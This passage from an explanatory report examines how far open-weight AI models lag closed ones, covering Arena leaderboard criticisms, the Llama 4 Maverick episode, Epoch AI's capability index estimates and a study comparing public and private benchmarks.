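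Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can't fully separate an answer's length from its quality. An answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and the explanation may also make it better, so the correction may take away credit that a model deserves. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone, because newer models seemed to be getting more expressive.

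### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns how it treats developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models and thought Arena was showing them too rarely. Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

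The paper's best-known finding is that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names, see how they scored, and publish only one. Singh and colleagues collected random battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

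When a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score is inflated. Each rating depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited, and the version with the highest rating has probably been lucky. If luck typically moves a rating by 10 points and a developer tests 27 identical copies, the best one will on average score about 20 points too high.

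Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which were rated 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between scores can pick one that noise has raised.

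The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much variation the simulation assumes. It estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. An 11-point gain couldn't explain the gap of 174 points in 2023 or 49 in 2026. But it is larger than the gaps of 7 points in 2024 and 5 in 2025, so private testing could have decided which side appeared to be ahead in those years.

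New votes remove only the advantage that came from luck, so a version that really does appeal more to Arena's visitors stays ahead. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the point that hiding the other scores rewards developers for gaming the ranking.

The second complaint is about unequal exposure. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. More battles don't raise a rating directly, but they give the developer more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated how the data was divided:

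| Type of model | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| Closed | 61.4% |
| Open-weight | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source | 8.9% |

Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. LMArena said the paper's figure for open models was far too low and put the share at 40.9%, but the figure it disputed covered only fully open-source models. The two open categories in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree.

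Developers who serve their own models also see every prompt those models receive. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open weights, the developer can request only 20% of the data from the model's battles.

To find out what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with another AI model judging the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

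| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. One reason may be that people repeat prompts, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The experiment does show that a developer can train for this kind of prompt without making a model better in general. It provides little evidence of how much large developers gained, since they may already have plenty of similar data from their own users.

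Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones, a fairly small difference. Removing models can still distort ratings when the prompts change. In the paper's simulation of four models, the ranking of all four changed when one was removed halfway through, just as the mix of tasks shifted. Visitors' prompts on Arena did shift, with Russian rising from 1% of them in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

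Most of these advantages went to closed developers, so they probably made the open-weight gap look wider than it is. Easy prompts have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured the two together. Arena has since changed some of its practices, and in September 2025 it began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public version.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

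Meta, then a leading developer of open-weight models, used private testing the most. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private versions and then published one that ranked second on the leaderboard. This "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the model whose weights people could download.

Surge AI says that Meta had tuned the experimental version for Arena. When asked what time it was, that version replied with bold text, bullet points and emoji, and never answered the question. Stanford HAI reports that critics said Meta had used special versions to improve its ranking and might have trained on benchmark questions, and that Meta disputed this.

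The downloadable model did much worse. Sample results published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, place the experimental version just below Grok 3 and just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 text board, Grok 3 ranked 158th, Gemini 2.5 Flash 161st and the downloadable Maverick 260th. Some of that difference may come from style control, which would penalise the experimental version's formatting. For a few days in April 2025, the leaderboard showed almost no lag, based on a model that nobody outside Meta could download.

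### Kimi K3 on three boards

Arena runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work, and other organisations publish ratings on the same kind of scale. In the summer of 2026, these ratings differed widely on how Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Kimi K3 took first place in July on Arena's board for front-end coding (building websites and user interfaces), with a rating of 1,679. According to Mozilla, it led in six of the seven types of front-end task. It came eleventh on the text board, 23 points behind Fable 5, although Axios reported that it was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

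The third board, GDPval-AA v2, is published by Artificial Analysis and compares models on professional knowledge work. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 there by 92 points. By the formula above, Fable 5 should win 63% of direct comparisons, compared with 53% on the text board. This was the largest Elo gap Mozilla found between the two models on any benchmark with scores for both.

Ratings can't be compared across boards, because each board has its own opponents and starting point. Kimi K3's 1,679 for front-end coding doesn't mean it was better at coding than at chat. Only gaps within a board translate into win rates, and even those depend on the judges and the tasks. CAISI's Elo-like scores, for example, come from test questions rather than votes.

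The type of work probably explains much of the disagreement. A visitor can look at two web pages and quickly choose the better one. Professional work depends more on using long documents reliably and on polish, and Moonshot conceded that Kimi K3 was still behind in conversational polish. In July, a buyer who wanted a model to build websites could reasonably have concluded that the lag was gone, but one who wanted long reports had good reason to keep paying for a closed model.

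## One index from many benchmarks: Epoch AI's estimates

The three leaderboards gave different results for Kimi K3 partly because each had its own tasks and scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind and described it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Epoch AI has used the index twice to estimate the open-weight lag. Its latest estimate, from May 2026, is four months. The same scores also support a lag of six or seven months, depending on how the lag is measured.

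### How Epoch AI fits the index

Each model has a single number for its capability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Each benchmark also has a slope, and the three numbers together give the score that a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

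This is the same S-shaped logistic curve that Arena uses, with a benchmark in place of the second model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

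| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

So the same gap in ECI points can produce different gaps in percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Two models 8 ECI points apart, one 4 points below a benchmark's difficulty and the other 4 points above it, should score 42% and 58% with WeirdML's slope, and 30% and 70% with ARC-AGI's. If the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for both models, they get almost the same score.

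The formula can place models that took different benchmarks on the same scale, as long as other models connect those benchmarks. In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes both and scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, so the second is 20 points harder. Model B takes only the first and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above A. Model C takes only the second and scores 50%, which puts it 20 points above A. C is therefore 10 points more capable than B, although they have no benchmark in common.

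Nobody knows the slopes in advance and every score contains some noise, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses only the scores, not release dates, developers or training compute, so the fit has no built-in assumption that newer models are better or that open-weight models are behind. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

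The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, measurements by the research group METR showed that the length of tasks models could complete roughly doubled with every 5 points. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

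### The estimate of May 2026

For each of the 148 days from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model released by that day with the frontier.

The score gap is the simpler half of the calculation. The table below shows how to get it from the scores Epoch AI published with the estimate.

| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap |
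|---|---|---|---|
| January 1–26 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 7.7 |
| January 27 – February 4 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| February 5–18 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 7.7 |
| February 19 – March 4 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 8.4 |
| March 5 – April 19 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 9.5 |
| April 20–22 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
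| April 23 – May 28 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 |

The average, weighted by the number of days, is 8.2 points, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The table leaves out Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which Epoch AI doesn't label as open or closed in its data. Counting it as open would lower the average by less than 0.2 points.

For each of the 148 days, Edwards and Emberson looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average lag.

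Epoch AI defined "significantly" using a bootstrap, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data behind it. It repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, with some scores appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitted the whole index each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead of the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits.

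The comparisons are paired, meaning that both models' scores come from the same refit. This matters because errors in the index tend to move models together. Kimi K2.6's interval (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with GPT-5.5 Pro's (155.8 to 167.5), but the overlap doesn't by itself show that the open-weight model could have been level with the frontier. Each interval extends much further above the model's estimated score than below it, probably because some refits raise the whole top of the scale. In those refits, Kimi K2.6 can reach 159 and still be well behind.

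With this rule, the average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, because a closed model that wins 94% of the refits still counts as matched. The rule also makes the estimated lag shorter when the data are worse, because a model with few or inconsistent benchmark results has a wide range of possible scores and can more easily win one refit in twenty. An equally reasonable test would be when the open-weight model became significantly better than an older closed one, which would give a lag longer than six months. Four months is best understood as the shortest lag that the data don't rule out, and the six-month figure is closer to what most people mean by catching up.

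### Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. Its score of 151.6 was 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro's. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points.

The lag hardly changed, because it depends on when closed models passed 151.6, and that had happened months before. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro held the record, slightly below that level, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.5. The lag on April 20 then depends on which of the older record-holders Kimi K2.6 counts as having matched:

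| Latest record-holder that Kimi K2.6 matched | Last day of its record | Lag on April 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | November 17, 2025 | 5.1 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 10, 2025 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 4, 2026 | 2.5 months |

The first row applies if Kimi K2.6 must have the higher score. Under the 5% rule, either of the other rows could apply. Gemini 3 Pro was only 1.9 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro only 2.6, both small leads compared with the models' margins of error. Accepting one more statistical tie shortens the lag by weeks, because the lag is then measured from the last day a later model held the record.

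### The estimate of October 2025

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, gave a headline lag of three months. The more exact figure was an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with a score gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

This estimate also counted a statistical tie as catching up. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. If a higher score had been required, the lag would have been about 16 months, ending with Llama 3.1 405B. That Llama model counted as tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so the measured lag was zero for part of that summer.

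The averaging was different, though. In October, Emberson averaged over capability levels, measuring the time between the closed and open-weight models that reached each one. In May, he and Edwards averaged over days. The closed frontier rose by less than half a point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, so that period has very little weight in an average over capability levels but a great deal in an average over days.

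Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as "widening slightly" between the two estimates. This change is weak evidence of a trend because four months is well inside October's interval, the two periods differ in length, and the two averages weight slow years differently.

Epoch AI has also used the index to compare countries. It reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This lag is longer than the open-weight lag over much the same period, partly because the best open-weight model was not always Chinese. In the summer of 2024 it was Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

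### Turning a score gap into months

Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the score gap by the speed of the frontier:

lag in years = score gap / frontier's gain in points per year

The frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about 7 months of progress. At the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, the same gain would take 16 months. The confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 6 to 9 months at the faster rate.

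Epoch AI got the figure of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set records. The seven-month figure therefore measures progress along a smooth trend and ignores exact release dates, much like the fitted lines that scaling01 prefers.

So lags of four, six and seven months can all describe the first five months of 2026. The four-month figure counts statistical ties as matches. The six-month figure doesn't, but it is measured from the last day before a better closed model came out, which slightly overstates the open-weight model's ability. The seven-month figure does neither, but it assumes that the frontier moved at its average speed.

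Over short periods that assumption can be badly wrong. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 with a score of 133.1, more than 9 points behind OpenAI's o1. At 14 points a year, that gap corresponds to eight months. But the closed frontier had passed 133.1 only three and a half months earlier, when o1-mini raised the record by more than 6 points in one day.

Epoch AI's own comparison suggests the opposite. It compared the May score gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

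When the frontier speeds up, the score gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. If open-weight models stay six months behind, they trail by 3 points when the frontier gains 6 points a year and by 7 points when it gains 14. If they instead stay 8 points behind, the same speed-up cuts the lag from 16 months to about 7, even though they are no closer in capability. The lag in months is more useful to a defender who wants to know how much time there is to prepare, while the gap in points is more useful to someone choosing a model to buy, because the age of the closed model that an open one matches doesn't affect how well it does the work.

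The rate of 14 points a year may not apply to every kind of work either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up may be less general than the headline figures suggest, because much of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. In a field where the frontier has moved more slowly, the same score gap would mean a longer lag.

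The forward-looking lag can be longer. By September 1, 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had been out for almost six months, and no open-weight model in Epoch AI's data had reached its score.

### Scores that change afterwards

Every new result changes the fit, so old scores change too. These shifts can be large compared with the gaps Epoch AI is measuring, though it calls them slight. In October 2025, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was 10.4 points behind GPT-5. In the scores published with the May 2026 estimate, the gap was 7.8 points.

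The next revision instead widened the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 from 7.8 points to 10.7. Between May and September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 151.6 to 151.0. Repeating the day-by-day calculation for January to May with the September scores gives an average gap of about 9 points. That is still inside the published interval, but the revision increased the gap by as much as the difference between the October and May estimates.

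Missing models cause a similar problem. A gap measured soon after a release can be too wide because the newest open-weight models have too few test results. In October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI suspected that the gap looked too large because it had too few results for newer models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. That model later scored slightly below DeepSeek-R1, but a Qwen3 reasoning model that Alibaba had released in July 2025 scored 3.6 points above DeepSeek-R1.

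### The gap since May

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to October 29, 2026, has no newer average for the general index. Epoch's scores from September 1 are enough to calculate the gap on particular days.

In June the gap was 10.5 points. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.0, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, scored 162.5. A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with a score of 157.3, which cut the gap to 5.2 points. The first closed model to score above 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so the lag was 4.4 months on the day Kimi K3 was announced and 5.9 months by September 1.

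The closed frontier at that point consisted of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had released every record-setting model since December 2025, according to the scores as revised in September. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had briefly led in the scores published in May, but the revision put it below GPT-5.3 Codex. Open-weight models were months behind the two leaders but not behind most of the companies that sell closed models. Kimi K3 was level with Google's highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1), and slightly ahead of the best from xAI and Meta, although the differences are well within the margins of error.

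Closed models widened their lead again in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169. If Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model and its score hadn't changed, the gap was about 12 points. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of ten months. Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro's release would give only 7.6 months, because the frontier had been rising faster than usual. Both figures are probably upper limits, because Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model that may have a higher general score than Kimi K3.

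### Why the real lag may be longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low, one of which is that it suspects open-weight developers work harder on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The index can't correct for this because its formula treats higher scores as higher capability, even when a developer has trained for the benchmarks used in the fit.

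Epoch AI does guard against developers choosing which results to publish. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report low scores as well as high ones. This makes it harder for developers to hide a bad result, but it doesn't help if they have trained the model for the test.

A small trial at Epoch AI is consistent with the suspicion. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too little data to estimate the lag in months, but the tasks were new, so no developer could have prepared for them specifically.

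The second reason is that the index leaves out closed models that their developers haven't released. If one of these is ahead of the public frontier, the true lag is longer than the index's estimate by however long the developer holds the model back. Missing open-weight models make the index overstate the lag, as in October 2025, but anyone can test those models, so these gaps in the data eventually close.

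### One number for many skills

ECI assumes that a model's results depend on a single underlying capability, like the general ability that an IQ test is meant to capture. The assumption works reasonably well if models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming and science, but less well for a model with an unusual mix of strengths. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

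The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. Suppose open-weight models match closed ones on short exam questions but are far behind on long projects. The score gap would then depend on the mix of benchmarks in the index, and adding more long projects would widen the gap even if no model changed. Averaging over 41 benchmarks makes the result less sensitive to any one test, but the mix may still not match a particular user's needs.

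Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to the same level as the general one. In one example it gives, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At 14 points a year, that 5-point difference equals more than four months of progress, as much as the whole lag in the May estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on the cybersecurity index at six to seven months in October 2026. Some of the difference from the general index's four months may come from the later date, but the cybersecurity figure is more useful to someone who cares mainly about hacking or defence.

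## Public and private benchmarks compared: a study of 17 tests

One way to look for the effect of benchmark targeting is to compare the lag on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, with the lag on private ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher who runs the benchmark WeirdML, did this in *How far behind are open models*, published on the forum LessWrong in May 2026.

The best open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. This is probably partly because open-weight developers work harder on public benchmarks than closed developers do. But the two sets of benchmarks also differ in other ways, and most of the known errors in the data make the difference look bigger than it is.

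### Starting and stopping the clock

Ihle set thresholds on each benchmark, usually one at every 5% of the score, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed each threshold to when the first open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and crossed new thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, which gives a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. When the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, Ihle counted the lag only once. The 17 benchmarks produced about 110 lags.

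An open-weight model can stop several clocks on the same day. Suppose that closed models reach 30% in March, 40% in July and 50% in November, while open-weight models stay below 30% all year. In January, a new open-weight model scores 50%:

| Thresholds (invented figures) | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | March | January | 10 months |
| 35% and 40% | July | January | 6 months |
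| 45% and 50% | November | January | 2 months |

The three lags average 6 months. By the formula used so far, the new model is only 2 months behind, because a closed model first scored 50% in November. Ihle's method measures how long the gaps lasted before the new model closed them, and some had been open since March.

One reader questioned a data point that put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind. The reader pointed out that a closed model had first beaten Kimi K2.5's score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 only about six months before Kimi K2.5 was released. Ihle agreed that the model was less than ten months behind, but said it had closed a gap that had lasted about ten months, which belonged in the comparison.

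The method therefore gives longer lags than an estimate made on the day of a release. If closed models improve at a steady pace, its result is close to the average lag over all the days between two open-weight releases. This is one reason to be careful in comparing Ihle's figures with Raschka's 93 days for December 2026, which is one model's lag on one day, measured on a different index.

Ihle dates each lag by the release of the open-weight model that ended it. Dating lags by the closed model's release would make recent ones look short. For thresholds that closed models first crossed in January 2026, the average would include only those that open-weight models had also crossed by late May, so no lag counted could be longer than five months. Longer lags would be left out because they hadn't ended yet. Ihle's method avoids this problem, so recent lags are comparable with older ones, but it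 can't show how long open-weight models will take to cross the remaining thresholds.

### The trend since DeepSeek-R1

Ihle drew a smoothed curve through the lags for each set of benchmarks. On both curves, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result as far back as July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, Chinese models were further behind than the best open-weight models overall.

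No benchmark is in both sets, so Ihle takes the similar curves as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. But the two sets share models, so one strong open-weight release can end the measured lag on benchmarks in both sets on the same day. The curves would therefore tend to move together even if the trend were mostly the result of a few well-timed releases. The Arena votes support the trend somewhat better, because they come from people rather than benchmarks, and the open-weight gap there was also at its smallest in early 2025.

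There is little data from which to infer a trend. There are between six and seven lags per benchmark, spread over about three years, so the latest part of each curve depends on a few releases. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimates a steady lag of about six months rather than a growing one.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months is at the bottom of Ihle's range for public benchmarks in the first months of 2026, and its six-month figure, which doesn't count statistical ties as matches, is at the top. Ihle took almost all of the scores from Epoch AI's collection, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be with independent data.

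### Evidence from WeirdML

WeirdML, one of the eight private benchmarks, is Ihle's own. It consists of small machine-learning problems with unfamiliar data. In one task, each example is a set of 512 points, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 examples to recognise the shape. In another task, the program has to predict the results of beginners' chess games from the moves.

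The program runs on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory and must finish within two minutes. The model then receives the program's output and accuracy, and can revise the code. It can submit up to five times, and the best submission counts. Most models attempt each task at least five times because results vary a lot between runs. The final score is an average over 17 tasks.

Standard methods often fail on these problems, which makes them harder to prepare for than exam questions. But WeirdML is only partly private, because Ihle has published descriptions of the six original tasks and keeps only the details of the newer ones hidden.

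Open-weight models were already lagging on WeirdML in 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which came out before the benchmark had results for GPT-5, reports that Llama's 405-billion-parameter model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open-weight reasoning model, didn't catch up with OpenAI's o1 models, and neither did an improved version in May 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek, but eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had caught up.

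This is compatible with the lag of 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, because an open-weight model can cross some of a closed model's thresholds without matching the model. If a closed model raises the record from 30% to 50%, it crosses thresholds at 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. If an open-weight model scores 36% four months later, the lag at the 35% threshold is four months, while the lags at the other three keep growing.

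The same effect could explain some of the growth in the lag since January 2025. The thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed count as short lags in that month, while those it missed count as long lags later, when another open-weight model crossed them. So open-weight models were probably never quite as close to the frontier as the low point of the curve suggests, and the later rise partly reflects the thresholds R1 missed.

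### Do open-weight developers target public tests?

Ihle suspects that open-weight developers fail to remove all benchmark questions from their training data, train for the tests, or both. Closed developers may do the same, so these practices would explain the shorter lag on public benchmarks only if open-weight developers gain more from them.

Lambert, too, suspects that the leading Chinese developers work harder on benchmarks, and says their motive is to seem close behind the best closed models. In Interconnects, Lambert cites WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as unfamiliar tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, but firmly rejects the idea that overfitting to benchmarks explains all of the Chinese developers' success.

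The longer lag on the private set may instead arise because the two sets test different skills. The public set is mostly exam questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with two tests of programming and computer use. The private set includes very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), trick questions about everyday situations (SimpleBench), questions about long stories (FictionLiveBench) and METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. If open-weight models are weaker at these skills, they would be further behind on the private set even if nobody had trained for the public one, so the longer lag wouldn't be evidence of targeting.

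Ihle also sorted the benchmarks by skill. The lag was clearly longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so this comparison can't show whether the longer lag comes from the skill or from the questions being private. A better test would compare public and hidden questions of the same kind. WeirdML could provide one because the same person runs its six published tasks and its hidden ones, although the best models already do very well on some of the published tasks.

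### Who ran the benchmarks

The quality of the scores also differs between the two sets. This table follows an audit that accompanied the study:

| Benchmarks | Who ran the models | Are the scores comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | | |
| GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | Epoch AI | Yes |
| Aider Polyglot | Aider's developer, plus outside submissions | Mostly, but settings vary |
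| Humanity's Last Exam | The benchmark's makers, plus five scores that Ihle added | Mostly, but not on the open-weight side |
| MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | The benchmarks' makers, plus outside submissions | No |
| GSM8K, MMLU | Largely the models' own developers | No |
| **Private** | | |
| WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons | Each benchmark's makers | Yes |
| FictionLiveBench | The website fiction.live | Mostly, but the grading method is undocumented |
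| FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI | Mostly, but OpenAI has access to most of the problems |
| ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize Foundation | Mostly, but some questions may have leaked |

Only six of the 17 benchmarks passed without reservations, three public and three private, and all four that failed are public. Developers' own reports supplied about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and most of those on MMLU. Both open and closed developers could have chosen favorable settings, so the lag could look longer or shorter as a result. Models nearly solved MMLU years ago, so that benchmark mainly affects the early part of the curve.

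Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, has a clearer bias. Epoch AI's collection had almost no scores for Chinese open-weight models on it, so Ihle added five from public and self-reported sources. Every threshold that an open-weight model was first to cross on this benchmark depends on one of those self-reported scores. If they are too high, the lag measured on public benchmarks is too short, and some of the difference between the public and private results comes from who reported the scores rather than what the models trained on.

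OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. If that access helped OpenAI's models, closed models crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag is too long.

ARC-AGI has a similar weakness. Its questions can't be downloaded, but testers have to send them to each model. Questions for a closed model go straight to its developer, while those for an open-weight model usually go to an independent hosting company. Closed developers therefore have more opportunity to collect the questions and train on them, which would also make the lag look longer than it is. The same could happen with any private test run through a developer's API. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, including their harder versions, make up half of the private set.

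### Faulty hosting

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so a test result depends partly on who runs it. Testers with private benchmark questions often hesitate to send them to the model's developer. Ihle, METR and Epoch AI instead run the model through other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data.

These companies sometimes run the model with software bugs or a poor setup, which can make its answers slightly worse, lowering its score and making the lag look longer. Closed models seldom have this problem, because their own developers usually run them. It also matters less for public benchmarks, because the questions are not secret and testers can use the open-weight developer's own service. Bad hosting can therefore produce the same pattern as benchmark targeting, with open-weight models doing worse on private tests.

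A small drop in score can add months to the measured lag. If a hosting bug lowers an open-weight model's score from 51% to 49%, the model misses the 50% threshold, and the measured lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. Testers can catch large errors by comparing several hosting companies, but Ihle warns that subtle ones are difficult to detect or rule out. Nobody knows how much of the lag on private benchmarks these subtle errors account for.

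### Missing models and lucky scores

The method works perfectly only if every important model has been tested on every benchmark. If the first open-weight model to cross a threshold is missing, the measured lag is too long, and if the first closed model is missing, it is too short. Ihle rejected a threshold when a missing model would probably have changed the result a lot.

Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made the first decision on each threshold. Ihle overruled some of those decisions, always to accept a lag that Claude had rejected. Claude also wrote nearly all of the study's code and the audit of the benchmarks. There is no sign that it favored closed models. Its reasons, the code and the data are all public, so other researchers can check them.

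Recent open-weight models are especially likely to be missing. Ihle had expected DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to shorten the lag more than it had by the time of the study. Ihle agreed with a reader that an official ARC-AGI-2 score of 40% or more for the model would add lags of about 5 months relative to closed models from November 2025 and 8 to 9 months relative to older ones. CAISI had already tested the model on that benchmark, but under different conditions, so Ihle was reluctant to mix CAISI's results with the official ones.

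Luck also affects which model crosses a threshold first. Suppose several models would each score 47% on average, but chance typically moves a result by 3 points. Each model then has about a 16% chance of scoring above 50%. If a benchmark tests five such closed models and two open-weight ones, the chance that at least one scores above 50% is 58% for the closed group and 29% for the open-weight group. Benchmarks usually test more closed models, so luck tends to make the first closed model cross too early, which makes the measured lag too long.

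### Beyond the private benchmarks

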